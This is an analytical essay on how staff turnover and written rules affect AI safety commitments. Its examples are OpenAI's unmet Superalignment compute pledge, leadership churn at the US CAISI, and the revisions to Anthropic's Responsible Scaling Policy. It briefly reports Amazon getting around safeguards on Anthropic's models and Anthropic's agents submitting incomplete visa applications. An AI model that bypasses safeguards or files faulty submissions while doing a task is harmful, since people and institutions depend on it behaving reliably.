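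Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work. The team got its computing from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not comment.

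One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented figure), the promise could have meant 2,000 chips for all four years, or 5% a year, which would be 500 chips each year. OpenAI could also have provided 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth, in which case nobody could have shown by May 2024 that it had broken the promise.

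The announcement was also vague about who would get the computing power. OpenAI dedicated the 20% to a problem, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said that many other teams would contribute. It could therefore have counted work done elsewhere in the company towards the 20%. The figure stayed on the public record, but the method for calculating it was either never written down or never shared with the team.

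In passages Mowshowitz quotes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its real share of OpenAI's computing at 1–2%. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team believed the company was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

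These percentages are shares of OpenAI's later total, so they are not directly comparable with the promise, which referred to the computing the company had secured by July 2023. Still, 2% would match even the lenient reading of 5% a year only if the total had grown two and a half times. Much of the testimony also comes from people who had wanted more computing. But the findings of the two investigations agree, and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

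### Who was left to enforce the promise

The announcement named nobody to check that OpenAI kept its promise, so enforcement depended on the people who cared about it. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's share. He lost that standing after the failed dismissal of Altman, and people familiar with the team denied reports that he was still leading it remotely.

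Leike kept asking and, according to the New Yorker, complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. He and Sutskever, who were credited with writing the 2023 announcement, both left in May 2024, within eleven months of the promise, and OpenAI broke up the team of about 25. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the only contributor the announcement named, had already lost his job.

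Turnover probably made things worse, but it does not explain how the shortfall began. Five of Kahn's sources said that access to computing deteriorated after the board crisis, which fits the loss of Sutskever's influence. Another said that the team had been short of computing from the start, while Sutskever was still chief scientist. Murati's reported answer that the commitment had never been realistic also suggests that the problem began before anyone left. Competition for chips is a strong rival explanation, because Superalignment needed the same scarce hardware that OpenAI was using to serve a very popular product and train new models.

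Dated budgets would help distinguish these explanations. If the team's share was already about 1–2% in autumn 2023, Sutskever's absence mattered little. If it dropped sharply in the first quarter of 2024 while other research teams kept their shares, his absence would look much more important.

### Forgetting and deliberate abandonment

A forgotten commitment and an abandoned one can look the same from outside, because in both cases the organisation stops doing what it said it would. They differ in whether the people making the decision knew about the commitment. If a manager cuts a team's budget without having heard of an earlier promise, a reminder might be enough to restore the money, but it will achieve nothing if the manager already knew.

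OpenAI's executives had plenty of reminders of the promise, which was less than a year old and on the company's website, and the team kept asking for computing power. If the New Yorker's account of Leike's exchange with Murati is accurate, at least one of the executives involved in the refusals knew what he was asking for and why. OpenAI therefore chose to abandon the promise, unless its leaders had never planned to keep it. Google also chose to end its weapons pledge.

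It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's leaders ever meant to provide the computing. Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and a promise that keeps worried researchers at a company is useful to it even if the company never keeps the promise. But executives can also make a sincere promise without working out what it will cost. A plan from mid-2023 that reserved particular chips for the team would be evidence that the promise was sincere.

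OpenAI might have had a defensible reason to change its mind. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach to safety based on rigorous testing and close feedback, which Kahn read as a move away from theoretical work on future systems. Dropping an outdated research plan can be the useful kind of forgetting that Stark describes. However, the refusals came before this explanation, and an organisation that drops a plan because of new knowledge should be able to explain what it learned.

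OpenAI could still forget the dispute as people leave. Murati and McGrew both left in September 2024, so within about fifteen months of the announcement the company had lost the people who asked for the computing power and two of those involved in refusing it. Altman and Brockman remain, but someone who joins a research team now may never meet a colleague who took part in the dispute. Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of trying to make people forget the promise. The company has left the announcement online, which counts against the idea that it is erasing the record, though it could still be happy if nobody mentioned the promise.

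Much of what happened to OpenAI's 20% computing commitment is now remembered by journalists and former staff. They can remind the public of it whenever OpenAI makes another commitment, and new employees can learn the story from them. But they do not attend the quarterly meetings where OpenAI allocates its computing, and journalists could report what those meetings had decided only after people left or spoke anonymously.

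## Appointments, dismissals and rotation in government AI bodies

After an election, a new government can replace the leaders of every agency within weeks, while most technical staff stay. New leaders can reshape the American and British AI institutes especially quickly because both date only from 2023 and neither has its own statute.

### How appointees and career staff share control

A US president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees. In *A Government of Strangers*, Hugh Heclo explained why these appointees often achieve less with their formal authority than they expect. Most know little about the department they join, have never worked with one another, and leave after about two years. Career officials know how the department works, whom to call elsewhere in government, and what went wrong the last time somebody tried the same idea.

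Heclo thought that career officials' main power over political appointees lay in withholding help, and that they seldom sabotaged them. An official who does exactly what a new appointee orders and volunteers nothing can let the appointee miss a budget deadline or break a procurement rule. Appointees therefore need help from people they may not trust. Heclo advised them to cooperate with officials but adjust their trust in each one according to how that official behaved, because an appointee who suspects everyone soon runs short of information.

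CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The president nominates the commerce secretary and the director of NIST, and the Senate must confirm both. CAISI's own director needs no Senate vote, so that post can be filled or vacated quickly. The scientists and engineers who test the models work under the director.

An administration can change much of an agency's policy without a new law from Congress. It can appoint a new head, cut staff, rename the agency and rewrite its instructions, or decide which findings the public sees. It also has some freedom over funding. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress supplied $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

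### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The AI Safety Institute's first known personnel dispute began among career staff under President Biden. In March 2024, VentureBeat's Sharon Goldman reported that some NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at the new institute. Christiano had helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT follow instructions. He had also estimated the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at perhaps 10–20%.

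Goldman's anonymous sources feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise an agency whose reputation depends on neutral measurement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has put a lot of money into reducing AI risk. The sources also said that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was pushing the appointment through without the usual process.

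Raimondo made Christiano head of AI safety that April anyway. The staff threat was much weaker than the one OpenAI employees had made five months earlier, because only some NIST employees objected and the institute could recruit without them. In 2026, under a different president, Transformer listed Christiano in the same role and described CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. The institute's directors have stayed for much less time. Bolton and colleagues found a similar pattern across the civil service, where politics affected departures among the most senior officials but had little effect at lower levels.

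### From safety institute to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration and a year after her appointment. The institute had reached agreements during her tenure with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). Directors chosen under one president often leave under the next, so the timing of her exit alone is weak evidence of a dispute over safety. She later joined Anthropic.

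The administration then planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation, according to Lawfare. Probation usually covers an official's first year, when dismissal is easiest. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new, and that the cuts might therefore be fatal to it. Selecting staff by probation status does not depend on their views on AI, but it affects young agencies most. The 497 planned dismissals covered all of NIST, and there is no public count of how many institute staff lost their jobs.

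The institute survived with new instructions. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with the institute's outside partners and added the aim of reducing ideological bias. In June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that national security had been used as a cover for regulation and censorship for too long, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

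Lutnick announced new goals for CAISI, but its main tool was still testing models under voluntary agreements. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Commerce renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's priorities. Most of those agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests changed.

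### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported Commerce's account that it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

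According to a different account in the Washington Post, summarised by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Other reports say he had been in the job for four days.

The two accounts conflict over whether Burns had started, but both could be right about the rest, since Commerce may have turned to Fall because the White House objected to Burns. The Post's account also includes a motive. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the government in court. But Burns's job at Anthropic was on his public LinkedIn profile, so Commerce almost certainly knew about it. If the White House really found out so late, the episode illustrates Heclo's point that appointees within one administration are often strangers to one another. The federal form that records the start and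 end of an appointment would show whether Burns ever held the post, but not why he lost it.

His removal had little visible effect on testing. By 5 May CAISI had signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Fall had been in charge for about two weeks, so other people had probably done much of the negotiating. The effect on recruitment may last longer. Most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and they have now seen one of their peers lose a government job, apparently because of his previous employer.

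Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He came to CAISI from a job advising the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He resigned on 20 July after three months as director.

A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). The department's April announcement had called Fall the "next Director" and, as quoted in the press, did not mention a limit. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became director of NIST on 30 June, and Commerce said that he had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates for Fall's job. He must have begun almost as soon as he arrived, which gives the official's claim some support.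 Commerce gave no other explanation, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

Raman, whose confirmation NIST (2026) had announced two weeks earlier, became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run all of NIST. Commerce said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had apparently not done so by mid-October.

Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Commerce's account, in which one candidate never took up the post and one temporary director left on schedule, suggests less instability. Either way, CAISI had no settled leader while the White House was deciding who should test AI models.

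### Rival groups in the White House

By mid-June 2026, several officials were competing to lead on AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes most of the positions in this table:

| Official | Post | What they wanted | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI and cryptocurrency adviser | Light regulation | Left the post in March to co-chair the president's science council |
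| Sriram Krishnan | AI adviser | Light regulation | Planned to leave by the end of June |
| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director, National Economic Council | A federal law overriding state AI laws; terms that suit industry | Became the main heir to Sacks and Krishnan inside the White House |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | An urgent response to the danger AI posed to banks | Gained a leading role, with help from chief of staff Susie Wiles |
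| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Less involvement by the Treasury | About to lose his head of policy, Thomas Lind |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Regained standing after he imposed them |

Sacks, a technology investor, said he left because the law limits special government employees like him to 130 days of service (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). But the limit applies to any 365-day period, and Sacks had been advising Trump for 14 months, so it may not fully explain his departure. He also kept much of his access, and Transformer still counted him among those with influence over Trump's decisions on Anthropic's models that summer.

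Cairncross and Bessent disagreed about who should handle the danger from AI hacking. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together.

Informal contacts could matter more than formal responsibilities. When Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Treasury has no general responsibility for testing AI, while CAISI does this work and had an agreement with Anthropic. But Bessent had the president's attention and the trust of large companies.

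### The June 2026 order and CAISI's publications

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the three agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary scheme for developers of such models.

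Under the scheme, a developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who would use their own early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. CAISI had been doing similar work for two years but was not one of the three agencies in charge.

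The opening section of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still praises the administration for removing constraints on AI developers and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Trump was adding oversight without giving up his earlier aims. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubted that he could do this well after cutting agencies so deeply. CISA, one of the three agencies, had lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

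A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI could continue testing and share its results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

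Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June that CAISI's reports had revealed security flaws in DeepSeek's models and so helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

The halt was either partial or short. By the end of July NIST had published a preliminary assessment by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, a powerful new Chinese model. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the assessment in a letter to Lutnick in August. He complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration had asked it to study in the 2025 AI Action Plan.

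National security is a plausible reason to withhold findings about an American model's hacking abilities, since a detailed report could help attackers. It is a less convincing reason to withhold findings about Chinese propaganda, where a lack of staff or a change of priorities at CAISI seems an equally likely explanation. The written instruction to CAISI would show what the White House had restricted.

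The Kimi K3 assessment is also limited evidence that technical staff could keep up a familiar routine without a permanent director. Moonshot AI released the model on 17 July and Fall resigned three days later, yet CAISI and its British partner finished a first assessment before the end of the month.

### How much influence CAISI had in June

On 12 June Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, told Dario Amodei that the government was placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to take both offline. They returned on 1 July, after Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and changed the models.

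Transformer argues that CAISI had little influence throughout. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities, but the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives CAISI a larger role in what followed. According to a US official, CAISI and the NSA judged that Anthropic's first changes were not good enough, and the company had to make more.

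These accounts probably describe different decisions. Political leaders decided whether to block the models, and technical staff then influenced what Anthropic had to fix before the models could return. Hall found a similar division in British economic policy, where officials shaped policy instruments and their settings more than the goals. CAISI's position was weak not only because of turnover but also because no law requires developers or other agencies to take its advice.

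### Turnover compared with the alarm over Mythos

In a little over a year, the administration went from renaming a safety institute to ordering classified tests of AI models. Staff turnover may explain this change. The main alternative explanation is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release, and by late April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access.

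Of the personnel changes, only the departures of Sacks in March and Burns in April came early enough to have contributed to Trump's June order. Krishnan was still at the White House when Trump signed it, and Fall resigned seven weeks later.

People who had not changed jobs took the best-documented steps toward the order. Bessent, Treasury secretary since January 2025, was among the first officials to warn about Mythos, according to Axios. He worked with Wiles to reopen talks with Anthropic and helped finish the order. Wiles had rarely dealt with AI policy before, but she took seriously his warning about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Sacks's absence may have made Bessent's task easier, though there is no public evidence that Sacks would have blocked the order.

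A dispute over Chinese models allows a rough comparison. Security officials wanted to discourage American companies from using them, but colleagues who feared harming innovation repeatedly prevailed, even after Sacks left his post in March. The administration took up the question again in July, after the release of Kimi K3. Here too, a new model seems to have mattered more than a change of adviser, although Sacks was still arguing against restrictions from outside.

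Alarm over Mythos is therefore the better explanation for why Trump signed an order and why it focused on cyberattacks. It doesn't explain as well why the Treasury shared control of the tests. The Treasury's role probably had more to do with Bessent's standing, and perhaps with CAISI's weakness after two changes of leader in a month. The NSA's role has an innocent explanation, since the agency is an obvious place for classified tests of hacking ability. Drafts of the order showing when the Treasury acquired its role, and who asked for it, would help to decide between these explanations.

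Personal hostility also played a part in the export controls. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages". Cybersecurity experts wrote to the government that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had found in Anthropic's, which suggests the company's poor relations with the White House affected how officials treated it. But OpenAI also had to hold back GPT-5.6 while it talked to the government, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

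### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Clayton had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the group reports to Trump and Wiles.

The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. None of the group's leaders comes from the Treasury, Commerce or Cairncross's office, the three that had competed in June, so the new body put a fourth set of people above them. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027.

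Sacks, who left his job in March, also kept his influence after this change. He is an outside participant in the task force. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science council, which he co-chairs, to study the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

His views are also hard to place on a scale from caution to speed. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, an NPR report, says that in September he supported the idea of a slowdown and told AI executives they didn't need anyone's permission to start one. Clayton, by contrast, told CNBC that month that he did not think a pause was a good strategy.

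Within two weeks of his appointment, Clayton was considering a legal duty on developers to report incidents. He said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Almost any new head would have faced pressure to require reports after the attack on Hugging Face and the recent case Clayton cited, in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. His background may also have mattered, since a former market regulator may well find mandatory reporting more natural than a technology investor would. His recommendations will be better evidence of his influence, especially if they differ from what developers had already promised in the September White House accord.

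### Rotation as a career in Britain

Britain has far fewer political appointees than the United States. Its officials serve governments of either party, so an election does not replace a department's senior staff. But officials often change jobs to get promoted, which has little to do with policy. An anonymous official told Civil Service World that civil servants "move on to move up" (Allott, 2025). They normally cannot be promoted in the job they already hold, so an ambitious official who has spent two years learning about AI has to leave the subject to earn more.

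Tom Sasse and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that this movement cost the civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost output. The institute has since proposed that each department's head should have to meet a target for staff turnover, including moves within the department.

Allott gives the example of Kathy Melling, who belonged to a team of policy experts at the Department of Health that the government disbanded in 2011 to save money. A smaller team took over the subject, which was still a priority, but nobody arranged a handover. Before leaving, Melling had sent colleagues her personal email address, and within weeks they were writing to her for help. She made several visits to the new team in her own time and found that they did not know where to look for the material her team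 had created.

Unlike selective attrition or appointments by a new president, rotation for promotion is unlikely to favour either side in a dispute about AI safety, since cautious officials and enthusiasts both want better jobs. But it may favour people with little attachment to any policy. Allott's anonymous source said that ministers dislike experienced advisers who keep explaining why an idea will fail, and Melling recalled that colleagues saw her team as "know-it-alls". A safety specialist who remembers why an earlier government adopted a precaution could easily get the same reputation.

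Ministers also change often. Peter Kyle replaced Michelle Donelan as technology secretary after Labour won the election of July 2024, and Liz Kendall replaced Kyle 14 months later. The AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded in 2023, continued to operate under all three.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. Kyle had been in post for seven months, under the same governing party and prime minister throughout. Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name four months later, under a new president. Since Britain had dropped the word without a change of leadership, Trump's election may not fully explain Lutnick's decision. However, the two decisions were linked. Britain made its change three days after Vice President JD Vance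 criticised excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, and British ministers wanted good relations with Washington.

### Specialists at the UK institute

The UK institute avoids some of the problems of rotation by hiring specialists from outside. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI and advises the prime minister on AI. The institute pays many technical staff an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay, so they can earn more without changing jobs.

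Transformer reports that Britain's institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which would put the British budget at up to about $90 million a year. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies. It has also had a temporary leader, but one who already had close ties to the rest of government. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director.

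The safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that CAISI found. Stable specialist staffing and money may both be reasons for the difference. The comparison may also be unfair to CAISI, which could have shared its findings privately with the companies or kept them classified. A better test would compare how many researchers stayed at each institute for two years or more, and how many vulnerabilities each institute found per researcher.

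Turnover among outside specialists carries different risks. A career official who leaves the institute usually goes to another department, where former colleagues can still call for advice. A specialist can go to an AI developer for several times the pay, and may then be unable to discuss the institute's work or the new employer's models. Specialists may also lack the contacts that career officials make by moving between departments. Leung's second job in the prime minister's office helps with this, but it makes much of the institute's access to government depend on one person.

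## Rules meant to outlast the people who wrote them

People who expect to lose control of an organisation can try to protect their policy by writing it into rules. A successor who dislikes the policy then has to change the rules, which takes time, attracts attention and may need someone else's consent. Senior safety posts often change hands within a year or two, so rules are one of the few ways a cautious group can influence decisions after it leaves.

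### Why groups try to bind their successors

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that a group in control of a government knows its opponents will probably take over one day. It gives agencies detailed mandates, strict deadlines and independent heads to make them harder for opponents to redirect. These restrictions also hamper the group's own allies while they are in office. Moe thought that groups knowingly accept a less effective agency in return for one better protected from their opponents.

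Opponents of a new agency usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for procedures that slow the agency down. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it required the commission to invite outsiders, including manufacturers, to draft safety standards before it could write its own. The process was slow, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1981.

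In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast studied how procedures can constrain agencies. Legislators can't foresee every decision an agency will face, but they can fix how it decides. If an agency must announce a plan and take comments, the people the plan would harm have time to object. Legislators can also set the burden of proof. Under US drug law, the manufacturer has to show that a medicine is safe and effective, so a new agency head who wants faster approvals still needs that evidence. Such rules can keep an agency serving the interests its creators cared about after those creators have lost power.

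But a procedure cannot guarantee a particular decision. A chief executive who has to read a critical safety report can still release the model. Rigid procedures also cause problems in a field that changes as fast as AI. Anthropic's first safety policy called for dangerous-capability tests every three months. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late because staff were improving the tests. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

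### Who can undo each kind of rule

The devices in this table run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Device | AI example | Who can undo it | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal norm | OpenAI's tolerance of informal talks between its researchers and outsiders | Senior managers, without announcing it | OpenAI dismissed two researchers who held such talks in October 2026, for disputed reasons |
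| Published framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting a trust | Eight revisions by July 2026, one of which dropped the pledge to pause |
| Board committee or trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large majority of shareholders | Gained powers over outside reviews in April 2026 |
| Contract with outside assessors | METR's access to Anthropic | Either side, by ending the arrangement or letting it lapse | Began in October 2026 |
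| Statute | California's SB 53, on AI developers' safety duties | The state legislature and governor, or Congress by overriding it | In force since January 2026 |

The order is not exact. A company needs an assessor's agreement to change a contract halfway through but can decline to renew it, so a trust may outlast a short contract. Publishing a rule mostly makes changes to it visible. When Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025, anyone could see the change, but nobody outside the company could stop it.

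### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It drew on ideas from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of new models, delay their release, or both (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

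Several features of the first version should have made the pledge hard to abandon. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It foresaw loosening the pledge substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It also wrote that it would not be acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk just because competitors' models did.

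The pledge remained in place through three revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated it as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic would withdraw or even delete a model if neither the required safeguards nor temporary substitutes could protect it. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

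Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to avoid stricter safeguards, much as drug law puts it on manufacturers. If staff could not make a case that a model was well below a danger threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. This rule seems to have worked at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons while still unsure whether its models had passed the threshold.

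Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe at each danger threshold, but says of its industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

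Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead.

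The second condition is very hard to meet, since one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Version 3.0 loosened the limits on what Anthropic can do but tightened some of the procedures it must follow. The company added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", for security and other safety work. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It may now argue that its models add little to a danger other developers would create anyway, an argument it rejected in 2023. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the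 report.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Second, Anthropic said the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it thought no company could meet the highest security standards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strictest of them "currently not possible".

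The policy's main argument was that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the others would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Yet Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", and it gave up the pledge before the pledge had required it to stop anything.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed the new documents but noted that they still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but on balance it preferred honesty about a company's limits to commitments the company would not keep. Other critics called the change a broken promise, because Anthropic staff had told them for years that the policy was binding.

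Both sides have a good point. Anthropic had always kept the right to amend the policy, and an impossible promise would have failed eventually. But competition was already an obvious problem in 2023, and the company addressed it explicitly and made the pledge anyway. People who trusted Anthropic because of that pledge could not have guessed from the text that ordinary commercial competition would be enough to end it.

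Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. By his own account, he began pushing for the rewrite the next month and led work on the new version. He believed the old rules pressured staff to conclude that a model fell below a threshold, since the alternative might be a pause that badly damaged the company. His role passes the tests of timing and mechanism for turnover as a cause.

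However, Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and already had close ties to Anthropic's founders, so he was hardly an opponent who had captured the company. Dario Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic made the pledge and when it dropped it. Moe's theory is about protecting a policy from rivals who take over later, but here the people who wrote the rule changed it themselves. Karnofsky may have affected how soon that happened and what replaced the pledge, but the competitive pressure would have existed without him.

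Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by version 3.4 the policy said it would "strongly consider pausing" outside the two situations too. Anthropic's pauses that summer showed that a company can stop work without having promised to, but outsiders have no commitment to hold it to if it doesn't stop.

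Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also made it harder for staff to check the company's claims. Anthropic had promised to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. The latest version guarantees the full reports to at least 200 employees, about a tenth of the workforce in February, and gives the others with that clearance a version with minimal deletions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. These are reasonable concerns, but Anthropic also relies on employees to notice when the public version leaves out too much.

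### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic. Its main power is to choose some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it to eventually choose a majority. It picked the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Trustees choose their own successors, so a chief executive cannot simply appoint friendlier ones.

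The Trust has turnover too. Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, and Jason Matheny, another early trustee, had already left. Because the remaining trustees choose the replacements, their outlook may outlast their terms, much as a founder's outlook can persist through hiring.

The Trust has only a limited say over the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The Trust therefore had no direct veto over version 3.0. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it the right to receive regular briefings, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These powers matter because a board that depends on the chief executive for information, as OpenAI's did in 2023, may find it hard to act on its doubts.

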